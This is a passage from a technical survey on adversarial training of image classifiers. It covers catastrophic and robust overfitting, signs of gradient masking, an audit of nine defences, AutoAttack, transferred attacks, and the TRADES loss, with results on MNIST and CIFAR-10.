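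The defended network had learned to recognise the attack it trained on, but its gradients also produced weaker examples, even against another model. Inception v4, a separate undefended network, misclassified 39.2% of the one-step examples made on the ordinary version of the first network but only 31.1% of those made on the defended version.

During training, a developer can compare the FGSM loss with the PGD loss on a few batches, or check whether adding a random step makes FGSM much stronger. Another warning sign is a transferred attack that does more damage than white-box FGSM. Training on PGD examples addresses the problem directly, while training on examples from frozen models only partly addresses it. On ImageNet, adding two frozen models raised the first network's ratio from 7% to 13%, and adding three raised it to 18%. The gradients became informative again, but iterative white-box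 attacks still defeated these networks.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Researchers kept trying to repair one-step training because it takes much less computation than PGD training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, moved the start of the step to a random point, so their method amounts to PGD training with a single step of size α.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, using PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

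| Start of the training attack | Step size α | Training stopped early | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 8 | No | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Unaltered image | 8 | Yes | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random | 8 | No | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10 | No | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16 | No | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Random | 16 | Yes | 70.93% | 40.38% |

In Wong and colleagues' closest comparison on CIFAR-10, one-step training with a random start was between four and five points less robust than PGD training, which doesn't quite support their conclusion that it is as effective. Seven-step PGD training of the same kind of network, with the same techniques for speeding up training, gave 50.69% accuracy under PGD but took 69 minutes instead of 12. On MNIST at ε = 0.3 the gap was smaller, with 88.77% for one-step training and 89.90% for PGD training.

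Results with early stopping show that the networks with 0.00% accuracy had been fairly robust earlier in training. Wong and colleagues called this sudden loss of robustness catastrophic overfitting.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked the collapse in a CIFAR-10 network trained with plain FGSM at ε = 8. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average PGD loss had never been more than 5% above the FGSM loss, so FGSM had been solving the inner maximisation about as well as PGD.

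They also tracked gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its allowed region. A value of 1 means the two gradients always point the same way, which makes FGSM reliable. Alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, leaving the gradients almost unrelated. The network had moved from a robust solution to something like the degenerate minimum described by Tramèr and colleagues.

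A network with one convolutional layer and only four filters, small enough to inspect, collapsed in the same way at ε = 10. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified fine noise. A tiny change to the pixels could switch many ReLU units from off to on, which changed the gradient. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set this filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse. They could not find such filters in deeper networks, so the same explanation may not apply there.

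### Why a random start helps, and for how long

Wong and colleagues thought the random start helps because it varies the training examples. Plain FGSM moves nearly every pixel by exactly ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes. PGD perturbations did include more of these smaller changes against their collapsed networks than against robust ones. A step of 16 moves every pixel to the edge of the allowed interval wherever it started, which would explain the 0.00% in the table.

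Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that the random start helps mainly by making the perturbations smaller, since a linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. At ε = 8, their formula gives a typical change per pixel of about 7.1 levels with a step of 10, and the full 8 with a step of 16. Both explanations therefore predict the collapse at 16, and it took two further experiments to tell them apart.

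The first experiment used ten-step PGD training but pushed every pixel to the edge of its interval, which removed the intermediate changes. Accuracy under PGD was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. The second experiment used FGSM with a step of 7 and no randomness. With early stopping, this gave 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for the full step of 8. These results are strong evidence against the need for varied examples. A drawback of the shorter step is that the network trains on a smaller region than the one it has to defend.

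*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) suggests a third explanation, that the random start helps a network recover once a collapse has begun. To test this, the researchers trained a network with plain FGSM and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse occurred. The network kept its robustness through several collapses and recoveries. Training with a random start but no PGD batches still collapsed after about 15,000 batches. This explanation is compatible with the one about perturbation size, because smaller perturbations could delay the collapse and recovery could limit its damage.

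By every account, a random start only delays the collapse of one-step training. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that it postponed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. *Fast is better than free* trained its one-step CIFAR-10 networks for 30 epochs. The random start also fails at larger perturbation limits. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, it raised the largest ε at which one-step training worked from 6 to 9, and at ε = 10 accuracy under PGD was zero.

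A single successful run can also be luck. Wong and colleagues trained an MNIST network ten times with Tramèr and colleagues' random step, which starts from a more restricted set of points. Accuracy under PGD averaged 34.6% with a standard deviation of 36.1 points, so some runs must have done far better than others. With Wong and colleagues' own random start and a full-size step, accuracy averaged 86.2% with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

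### Detecting and preventing the collapse

Wong and colleagues detect a collapse by running five steps of PGD on one batch of training images after each epoch. With 128 images per batch, this needs 640 gradient computations, less than 1% of the work in an epoch of one-step training on CIFAR-10. A sudden drop in accuracy on the attacked batch means that training has collapsed, and the developer can return to weights saved earlier.

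Stopping at that point preserves some robustness but leaves the network undertrained. In the table above, it lowered clean accuracy by about 14 or 15 points. At ε = 16, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's one-step training with a random start and early stopping reached 22.24% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training.

Their alternative, GradAlign, keeps FGSM accurate by adding a penalty to the training loss. For a random point x + η in the allowed region, the penalty is the average of

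1 − cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)).

GradAlign's penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way. Networks trained with it did not collapse after 200 epochs or at limits as high as ε = 32, but it made FGSM training about three times slower. Plain FGSM training needs a quarter of the forward and backward passes of the seven-step PGD recipe, so GradAlign cancels most of that saving.

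A second gradient step also helps, but two-step PGD training still collapsed at larger perturbation limits in their experiments. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* describes two-step training as FGSM that starts from an adversarial perturbation instead of a random one. Its method aims to get such a perturbation from information already gathered during training.

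*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) compares several remedies under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning. The experiments date from 2023. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks trained and tested at the same limit.

| Training | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 43.17% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
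| FGSM with GradAlign | 44.82% | 30.05% | 19.60% |
| N-FGSM (FGSM with stronger noise) | 44.43% | 30.32% | 19.06% |
| N-FGSM with Lin's penalty | 44.79% | 30.76% | 20.18% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 42.97% | 28.63% | 18.52% |
| PGD, at least 10 steps | 46.95% | 33.30% | 22.29% |

Lin's penalty discourages "abnormal" adversarial examples, which lower the loss even though the attack is meant to raise it. Misleading gradients produce these examples, as in the one-pixel example. The penalty added little to N-FGSM at these limits because N-FGSM had not collapsed. With any of the remedies that worked, one-step training came within about two to three points of PGD training.

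The results also depend on the network. On the larger WideResNet-34, training with a random start collapsed even at ε = 8, with 0.00% accuracy under PGD. N-FGSM with Lin's penalty reached 50.07%, and ten-step PGD training reached 53.70% but took more than five times as long. Anyone who applies a one-step method to a new network therefore has to repeat the PGD check.

Methods designed for PGD training don't necessarily prevent the collapse. Lin added the TRADES penalty to one-step training with a random start. Accuracy under PGD at ε = 8 was 35.56% with a small penalty and 11.29% with a penalty six times as large. At ε = 12, both versions scored below 1%.

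### Robust overfitting

Models trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 lose robustness more gradually. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the training of Mądry and colleagues at ε = 8, reducing the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150, and measured accuracy under ten-step PGD throughout. Test accuracy under this attack peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on adversarial versions of the training images kept falling.

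Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. They contrast it with ordinary training, where test performance usually keeps improving, or at least does not get much worse, as training error approaches zero. PGD training kept fitting the training images and their perturbations long after this had stopped helping with new images.

The PGD check for catastrophic overfitting would not detect this decline, because it uses training images, on which the network is still improving. Detecting the decline requires held-out images, which the network has never trained on. The sign is a widening gap between robust accuracy on the training images and on the held-out images. Attack strength doesn't explain this gap, since accuracy rises on the training images and falls on the held-out images under the same attack.

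TRADES has the same problem. In Rice and colleagues' reproduction, its accuracy under PGD fell from 55.9% at its best to 49.4% at the end of training. Its published result of 56.6% came from an early checkpoint, meaning weights saved partway through training. PGD training stopped at its best point scored 56.8%, so much of the apparent advantage of TRADES came from when training stopped. The same was true of several other methods that had been reported to improve on PGD training. A fair comparison of two defences therefore requires choosing the stopping point in the same way for both.

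Early stopping is the simplest remedy for fading robustness. The developer sets aside some training images for validation, attacks them with PGD after each epoch, and keeps the weights with the highest accuracy under attack. With 1,000 validation images and ten PGD steps, this check adds about 10,000 gradient computations to the roughly 400,000 in an epoch of the CIFAR-10 recipe. The measured accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a decline of eight points but too large to identify the best epoch exactly.

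Rice and colleagues chose the best checkpoint using the test set, so their figures for it are slightly too favourable. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error is about half a point, so choosing a lucky epoch can't explain the 8.2-point drop. A builder should still choose the checkpoint on validation images and use the test set only once.

Of the other remedies, only additional unlabelled images improved much on early stopping. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly made the decline in robustness smoother, but it also lowered the peak. Penalties on large weights and stronger image augmentation reduced the decline to varying degrees, but when training ran to the end, none of them did better than early stopping.

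Another option is weight averaging, which uses a running average of the weights over many updates as the final model to even out fluctuations between updates. An average that extends far into the decline would still include overfitted weights, so its end point should also depend on validation images.

### Explanations of robust overfitting

Researchers don't agree on what causes robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues considered double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again as networks grow. They found this pattern in adversarial training too, but changing the network's size did not remove the overfitting.

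Lin argues that ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting all happen because networks memorise certain training patterns too strongly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's results suggest that robust and catastrophic overfitting are separate problems. The networks they trained with GradAlign never showed catastrophic overfitting, but robustness on test images still declined slightly when training continued beyond 30 epochs. Lin also writes that remedies for robust overfitting don't prevent catastrophic overfitting. Memorisation could still contribute to both, but builders have to guard against each separately.

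The attacker's objective may also affect the late decline. In the experiment by Robey and colleagues described earlier, the decline almost disappeared when the attacker targeted classification errors instead of cross-entropy. Memorisation alone doesn't obviously explain this difference, unless the new objective also makes the training examples harder to memorise.

The table lists the sign and the main remedies for each failure.

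| Failure | Defence affected | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label leaking | One-step training that uses the correct label | Accuracy on FGSM images exceeds clean accuracy | Aim the attack at a random or the least likely class, or use several steps |
| Degenerate minimum | One-step training, with or without unaltered images | A random step or a transferred attack does much more damage than FGSM | PGD examples; examples from frozen models as a partial remedy |
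| Catastrophic overfitting | One-step training; two-step PGD training at large ε | PGD accuracy falls to almost zero within about an epoch while FGSM accuracy jumps | PGD check after each epoch, GradAlign, more attack steps |
| Robust overfitting | PGD training, TRADES and one-step training | Robust accuracy falls on held-out images while robust training loss also falls | Early stopping on validation images, weight averaging |

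## Testing defended models with attacks

A failed attack does not rule out a better one, so the tester's best option is to use attacks that fail for different reasons, starting roughly with those that take the least effort.

1. State the threat model and a claim that a test could refute, such as 90% accuracy at ε = 0.031 against an attacker with full access. The attacker's computing time should not be limited. A defence that only makes each attack ten times slower is no more robust than before.
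2. Run white-box PGD with both cross-entropy and a loss based on the gap between class scores. Add steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used between 100 and 10,000 steps in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.
3. Transfer adversarial examples from other networks, including one trained in the same way as the target, and run at least one attack that uses no gradients.
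4. Compare the results of steps 2 and 3 for signs of gradient masking.
5. Run AutoAttack with its standard settings.
6. Design an attack for this particular defence, using everything known about how it works. If the defender changes the defence afterwards, repeat this step.

An image should count towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Suppose a model classifies ten unaltered images correctly, but one attack fools it on images 1 to 3 and another on images 3 to 5. Its accuracy is 70% under either attack alone, but the attacker can choose the better attack for each image, so its robust accuracy is 50%.

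### Signs of masked gradients

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a model's gradients are misleading the attack.

- A one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one, which probably means that the iterative attack is stuck at a local maximum.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one, although an attacker with the weights could run the black-box attack too.
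- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images. Without a limit, the attacker could turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog.
- Random sampling of 100,000 or more points in the allowed region finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger ε does not make the attack much more successful.

The wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples shows the second sign. Its accuracy was 95.1% against white-box FGSM but only 53.7% against FGSM examples made on an ordinarily trained network of the same design. Making those examples does not require the defended network's weights.

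The five checks can reveal a flawed test, but passing all of them does not prove that a test is sound, because the model may still have misleading gradients.

### An audit of nine defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, all of which were reported to be robust to white-box attacks, but without proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, under each paper's own threat model.

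The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.031 (about 8 on the 0–255 scale) except in the last row. It leaves out one method that detects adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly.

| Defence | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Tested with one gradient step only | 0% |
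| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training, ε = 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

The thermometer encoding defence hides a network's gradients by replacing each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The audit's attack ran the network unchanged to compute its output, but replaced the encoding's steps with smooth ramps to compute the gradient. These gradients were slightly wrong, but over many iterations they still led to adversarial examples.

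The original tests of the encoding combined with adversarial training had already shown a warning sign, because transferred examples reduced accuracy to 67%, well below the 80% measured under a white-box attack. In the audit, the combination scored 30%, worse than PGD training without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weak attack used in training. The robustness gained from min-max training is therefore limited by the strength of its inner search, and an added component that obstructs the search can make the model less robust.

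Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off some of the network's units each time it classifies an image. A gradient computed for one random draw gives little information about the next. The auditors averaged the gradient over ten draws at every step, and the defence failed on every image. PixelDefend uses a second network to move each image towards more typical images before classification. Gradients through this long computation vanish, so the auditors again used an approximation.

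Plain min-max training adds no such component to the network, and the audit could not bring its accuracy below the claimed figure. Athalye and colleagues also note that the original tests checked for all five warning signs.

Of the defences in the audit, cascade adversarial training is the most similar to adversarial data augmentation. It makes iterative adversarial examples on a first model, adds them to the training set, and trains a second model on this set with new one-step examples. It also adds a penalty that keeps a network's outputs for clean and altered images similar. The audit confirmed its modest claim of robustness. At the same perturbation limit of 0.015, the PGD-trained network kept more than 70% accuracy, over 50 points more than the cascade-trained network. The methods differ in more than their training examples, but a gap this large under strong white-box attacks is substantial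 evidence in favour of min-max training.

The audit did not cover Tramèr and colleagues' training with frozen models, because they claimed only black-box robustness for it.

### AutoAttack

The audit required a separate attack for each defence, which takes expertise and time. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that even researchers who followed published testing guidelines often overestimated robustness. They proposed AutoAttack, a test that combines four attacks with fixed settings, so it needs no tuning.

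Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size automatically. The first step size is 2ε, or 16 pixel levels at the usual CIFAR-10 limit, so that the search can cross the whole allowed region. In a run of 100 steps, the attack checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70, and then more often. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size did not change at that check. After each reduction, the search resumes from the best point found so far. Every update includes a quarter of the previous move.

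The first version maximises cross-entropy, whose gradient can become zero, and taking more steps cannot fix this. If the correct class has a score of 5 and two wrong classes have 3 and 1, the cross-entropy is 0.14 and its gradient is informative. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 leaves its answers unchanged, but the probability of the correct class is now so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient is then zero and the attack stops working.

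The second version therefore uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score),

where z_y is the score of the correct class. In the example it is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and multiplying the scores by 100 leaves it at −0.5. The loss turns positive when the model makes an error. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant, with a separate run of 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, that covers every wrong class.

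FAB, the third attack, searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, rather than for the highest loss within the limit. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as locally linear and steps towards it. The attack succeeds if the perturbation it finds is no larger than ε. FAB also tries nine target classes.

The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to an image and checks the model's scores, with up to 5,000 queries for each image. It uses no gradients, so misleading gradients can't affect it.

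One attack can succeed where another fails. On one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy fell from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67% under the cross-entropy version, 41.16% under the DLR version, and 40.22% under all four attacks together. Dividing that model's scores by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective. On another model, FAB fooled the network on no additional images, but Square Attack reduced accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. The four together reduced it to 18.50%, lower than any one alone, because they succeeded on different images.

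Croce and Hein also measured the effect of each improvement, averaged over 43 models. With cross-entropy loss, replacing the best standard version of PGD with Auto-PGD lowered accuracy from 54.84% to 54.00%. Changing Auto-PGD's loss to the untargeted DLR lowered it further to 48.53%. The loss therefore mattered more on average than the step size, although a few models with badly masked gradients may account for much of the difference.

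They then ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. For 48 of them, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 points for 8. Seven of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at ε = 8 had higher reported accuracy than Mądry and colleagues' network but lower accuracy under AutoAttack.

Using AutoAttack still takes some judgement. For defences with random components, Croce and Hein averaged each gradient over 20 runs of the network and left out the FAB attack, because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that random variation can stop them from fooling the network.

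Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test, not as the strongest possible attack. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, follows the same principle. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the ranking covered more than 120 models and listed each model's AutoAttack result beside its best known accuracy, which may come from a different attack.

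### The released models under stronger attacks

Mądry and colleagues released their trained networks, so other researchers could attack the networks directly. The first three rows of the table come from Mądry and colleagues' own tests, and the rest come from Croce and Hein.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, with the training settings | 93.2% | 50.0% |
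| Strongest PGD in the original tests | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 90.57% | 44.75% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 90.57% | 44.28% |
| FAB, targeted | 93.69% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 88.56% | 53.10% |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 88.50% | 44.04% |

The two sets of rows probably describe different training runs, since clean accuracy differs slightly between the original and later tests (98.8% and 98.53% on MNIST, 87.3% and 87.14% on CIFAR-10). Differences of a few tenths of a point between the sets therefore mean little. AutoAttack lowered the released networks' previously reported accuracies of 89.62% on MNIST and 47.04% on CIFAR-10 by 1.1 and 3.0 points.

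On MNIST, later attacks made little progress. Zheng and co-authors had lowered the network's accuracy to 88.79% by 2018, and the best entry in *MNIST challenge* lowered it to 88.00%. Testing only with FGSM, a weak attack, would have been far more misleading, overestimating the MNIST network's robustness by about seven points and the CIFAR-10 network's by twelve.

Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks on MNIST, even though it uses less information than the others. This is the second warning sign, so the MNIST network has some gradient masking. A likely cause is the thresholding filters the network learned in training. For example, if a filter subtracts 0.4, a pixel at 0.2 produces zero output and zero gradient, so PGD gets no gradient signal to raise it. But raising it by the allowed 0.3 would bring it to 0.5 and switch the filter on. A random search can find this change by trying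 it, while PGD can find it only if a random start puts the pixel above 0.4. This would also explain why restarts helped so much on MNIST.

One-step training on MNIST also compares less well with PGD training under AutoAttack. In Wong and colleagues' own tests, their one-step MNIST model came within about a point of PGD training, but under AutoAttack it scored 82.93%, 5.6 points below Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network. On CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues' model scored 43.21%, within a point of Mądry and colleagues', but this comparison is less informative because the architectures differ.

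### Transferred attacks and the value of augmentation

Training on FGSM examples provides some protection against an attacker who doesn't have the network's weights, even though white-box PGD reduces the resulting CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 0.0%. Mądry and colleagues made seven-step PGD examples on one network and tested them on another that had started from different random weights. The table gives accuracy for their wide CIFAR-10 networks.

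| Network under attack | Examples from an ordinary network | Examples from an FGSM-trained network | Examples from a PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 51.3% | 79.7% |
| FGSM training | 56.5% | 0.0% | 71.6% |
| PGD training | 86.0% | 86.3% | 64.2% |

FGSM training raised accuracy from 0.0% to 56.5% on adversarial examples made on an ordinary network. Examples made on a narrower ordinary network were less effective, and accuracy on them was 67.6%. FGSM training is therefore useful if attackers have only undefended models to work with, and it takes far less computation than PGD training. But PGD training gave much better protection, with an accuracy of 86.0%, barely below its clean accuracy of 87.3%.

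In every row, the most damaging examples came from a network trained the same way as the target. Testing the PGD-trained network only with examples from an ordinary network would overestimate its accuracy under transferred attacks by almost 22 points. Step 3 of the test therefore includes a network trained like the target.

The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network was about 14 points more accurate against seven-step PGD when the attacker did not have its weights. On MNIST, the strongest transferred attack was FGSM run on a different architecture. It left accuracy at 95.4%, about six points higher than the strongest white-box attack did. PGD is stronger than FGSM in the white-box setting, so a stronger white-box attack does not always transfer better.

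The best public result for augmentation comes from a 2017 competition on ImageNet photographs. Tramèr and colleagues entered a network trained with adversarial examples from frozen models. It came first among 70 defences in the first development round, with an average accuracy of 95.3% under the submitted attacks. They then released the network, and most of the leading final entries built on it.

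The winner of the final round averaged 95.3% accuracy but scored only 11.8% under its worst attack. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy randomly perturbed images before passing them to Tramèr and colleagues' network. It scored at least 53.6% under every submitted attack, including some that targeted the released network with full knowledge of its weights. Augmentation with frozen models was therefore a valuable part of a defence against varied attackers. The organisers had deliberately chosen easy test images, so these percentages would not carry over to ordinary ImageNet photographs.

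### Thresholding on MNIST

Much of the MNIST network's robustness comes from the data. More than 80% of an average image's pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and the network's first layer learned to threshold them. Mądry and colleagues also found that the output layer was biased towards some classes, similarly in two separate training runs. They suggest that the network had learned to be less likely to predict classes that are easy to attack.

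Researchers disagree about whether simple thresholding alone works as well as adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues rounded the pixels and got at least 88.6% accuracy at ε = 0.3, which is similar to PGD training, but Mądry and colleagues' hand-built thresholding failed completely.

One reason for the difference may be that rounding protects both background and ink pixels, while the learned filters protect mainly the background. When an attacker fades an ink pixel from 1 to 0.7, the output of a filter that subtracts 0.4 halves from 0.6 to 0.3. Hand-copied filters would therefore leave most of the ink open to attack, and the later layers of a network without adversarial training would not have learned to tolerate such changes. Mądry and colleagues do not describe their hand-built networks in enough detail to confirm this explanation.

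Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so a gradient-based attack has to work around it. Tramèr and colleagues used white-box iterative FGSM but do not explain how it handled the rounding. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, computed gradients as if the rounding were not there and added several attacks that need no gradients. Their network with rounded inputs kept 70% accuracy under an iterative attack and 64% under all attacks combined. The PGD-trained network kept 88%. Schott and colleagues also rounded the images during training, so the networks were not identical, but their results are the better guide because their tests were stronger. They show that PGD training is clearly more robust than rounding at ε = 0.3.

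Rounding fails at the edges of the pen strokes, where pixels are grey. With a limit of 0.3, an attacker can push roughly 47 of these pixels per image across the rounding threshold of 0.5, flipping each from 0 to 1 or back. Schott and colleagues found that changing 11 well-chosen pixels was enough to fool the rounded network on half the images. Those pixels could be anywhere in the image, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they show why 47 edge pixels can be enough to fool the network.

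Fewer pixels can cross the threshold at smaller perturbation limits. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) report in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a thresholding layer alone gave nearly the best known MNIST robustness at ε = 0.1. Mądry co-authored both that paper and the one reporting the failed hand-built networks, which suggests that the two results concern different designs and limits.

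Schmidt and colleagues also explain the effect mathematically. In one of their models, every pixel is +1 or −1 and each class has a typical pattern, from which individual pixels deviate at random. One example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a robust linear classifier needs many more, and the number grows with the number of pixels. Setting each pixel back to +1 or −1 according to its sign removes every perturbation smaller than 1, so the extra examples are no longer necessary. In the other model, pixels vary continuously around the class pattern, and Schmidt and colleagues prove that every learning method needs more examples to produce a robust classifier. CIFAR-10 photographs resemble this second model more closely.

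### Robustness under other distances

A network that relies on thresholds should resist many small changes but remain vulnerable to a few large ones. Researchers can test this with attacks limited by two other measures of distance. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes, and the ℓ0 distance is the number of changed pixels. An ℓ2 distance of about 1.4 can come from changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.05 or from changing two pixels from 0 to 1.

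Mądry and colleagues tested their MNIST network with PGD and reported that it also resisted ℓ2 perturbations, with good accuracy even at a distance of 4.5. Schott and colleagues attacked the released network with a wider set of methods and measured the median distance, at which the network misclassifies half the images.

| Network | ℓ∞: median / accuracy at 0.3 | ℓ2: median / accuracy at 1.5 | ℓ0: median / accuracy at 12 pixels |
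|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.08 / 0% | 1.1 / 8% | 9 / 19% |
| Ordinary, rounded inputs | 0.34 / 64% | 0.9 / 3% | 11 / 38% |
| PGD-trained | 0.34 / 88% | 1.4 / 35% | 4 / 0% |

Under ℓ2, an iterative gradient attack gave a median distance of 4.8 for the PGD-trained network, consistent with the original claim of strong ℓ2 robustness. The Boundary Attack, which sees only the predicted class, gave 1.4. This result refutes the claim and is another instance of the second warning sign. The network was still somewhat more robust than an undefended one, so Schott and colleagues exaggerate when they write that its ℓ2 perturbations are as small as an undefended network's.

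PGD training made the network less robust to ℓ0 attacks. Changing four pixels fooled it on half the images, compared with nine for the ordinary network. Schott and colleagues found these changes with an attack that adds black and white pixels until the network makes an error, then restores the original pixels one at a time as long as the error remains.

In the ℓ∞ column, the PGD-trained network's accuracy falls sharply just beyond its training limit, from 88% at 0.3 to 50% at 0.34, which is also the median for the rounded network. Mądry and colleagues saw a similar drop. A ranking at exactly 0.3 therefore favours networks trained for that limit.

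Schott and colleagues' own defence learns what images of each digit look like and chooses the digit that best explains the input. It had higher median distances under ℓ2 (2.3) and ℓ0 (22 pixels), but its accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 was only 8%. Rounding the inputs raised that accuracy to 77% but lowered the ℓ2 median to 1.3. Robustness under one distance is therefore poor evidence of robustness under another, even on MNIST, the easiest benchmark.

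Attacks that combine several changes to an image are also effective. Tramèr and colleagues rotated MNIST digits by 20°, which alone caused less than 5% error, and then ran iterative FGSM. Accuracy fell to 65% for both the PGD-trained network and their own network with rounded inputs. When they also flipped five random pixels per image, accuracy fell below 50% for both.

A defender can instead train on several kinds of perturbation. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) studied the trade-offs of doing so. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh combined an ℓ∞ limit of 4 with a limit of 2,000 on the sum of absolute changes, both on the 0–255 scale. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* notes that they do not mention restarting their attacks, so their robust accuracies might be lower in a test with restarts.

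## Raising robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and its cost in clean accuracy

Under AutoAttack at ε = 8, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network is 44.04% accurate. By 2024, researchers had used refined versions of min-max training to reach 73.71% at the same limit, with higher clean accuracy. The table shows some of the steps, with figures from RobustBench. A WideResNet is a residual network with widened layers, and the two numbers after its name are the number of layers and the widening factor.

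| Training | WideResNet | Images beyond the training set | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, Mądry and colleagues | 34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 34-10 | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| PGD with early stopping | 34-20 | None | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Tuned settings and weight averaging | 70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Tuned settings and weight averaging | 70-16 | Real, unlabelled | 91.10% | 65.87% |
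| CutMix and weight averaging | 70-16 | 1 million generated | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| Better image generator | 70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Larger network, more images | 94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Of the 29.7-point gain, 13.1 points came from better training and a larger network, without additional images. Generated images raised the accuracy of the 70-16 network by another 13.6 points, and the last 3.0 came from an even larger network and more images. This split is rough because most entries changed several things at once.

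### The TRADES loss

PGD training has a single loss, on the altered image, so a developer has no direct way to choose how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. TRADES, which Zhang and co-authors introduced in 2019, separates the errors a model makes on unaltered images from those that appear only under attack. In the earlier example of 1,000 test images, the model got 130 wrong without an attack and another 370 under attack. The TRADES loss has a term for each:

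L(θ, x, y) + β max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)), with the maximum over all allowed δ.

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities the model gives for image x. The KL divergence between two such lists p and q is Σ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ), which is zero when the lists are equal. During training, the attack searches for the perturbation that changes the model's prediction the most. Unlike ordinary PGD, it doesn't use the correct label.

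The number β sets how much the divergence counts relative to the ordinary loss. Suppose that, with two classes, one network gives the correct class a probability of 80% on the unaltered image and 50% on the worst altered one. Its ordinary loss is 0.22 and its divergence is 0.19. A more cautious network gives 60% on both, for an ordinary loss of 0.51 and a divergence of zero. With β = 1, the first network has the lower total loss (0.42 against 0.51), even though the attack leaves it undecided between the two classes. With β = 5, its total loss rises to 1.19, so the cautious network has the lower loss.

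TRADES scores nine points higher than Mądry and colleagues' network in the table, but PGD training with early stopping does just as well, on a network twice as wide. This fits Rice and colleagues' finding that much of the advantage of TRADES came from when training stopped. The best current result still uses the TRADES loss, with β = 5.

### Real images from outside the training set

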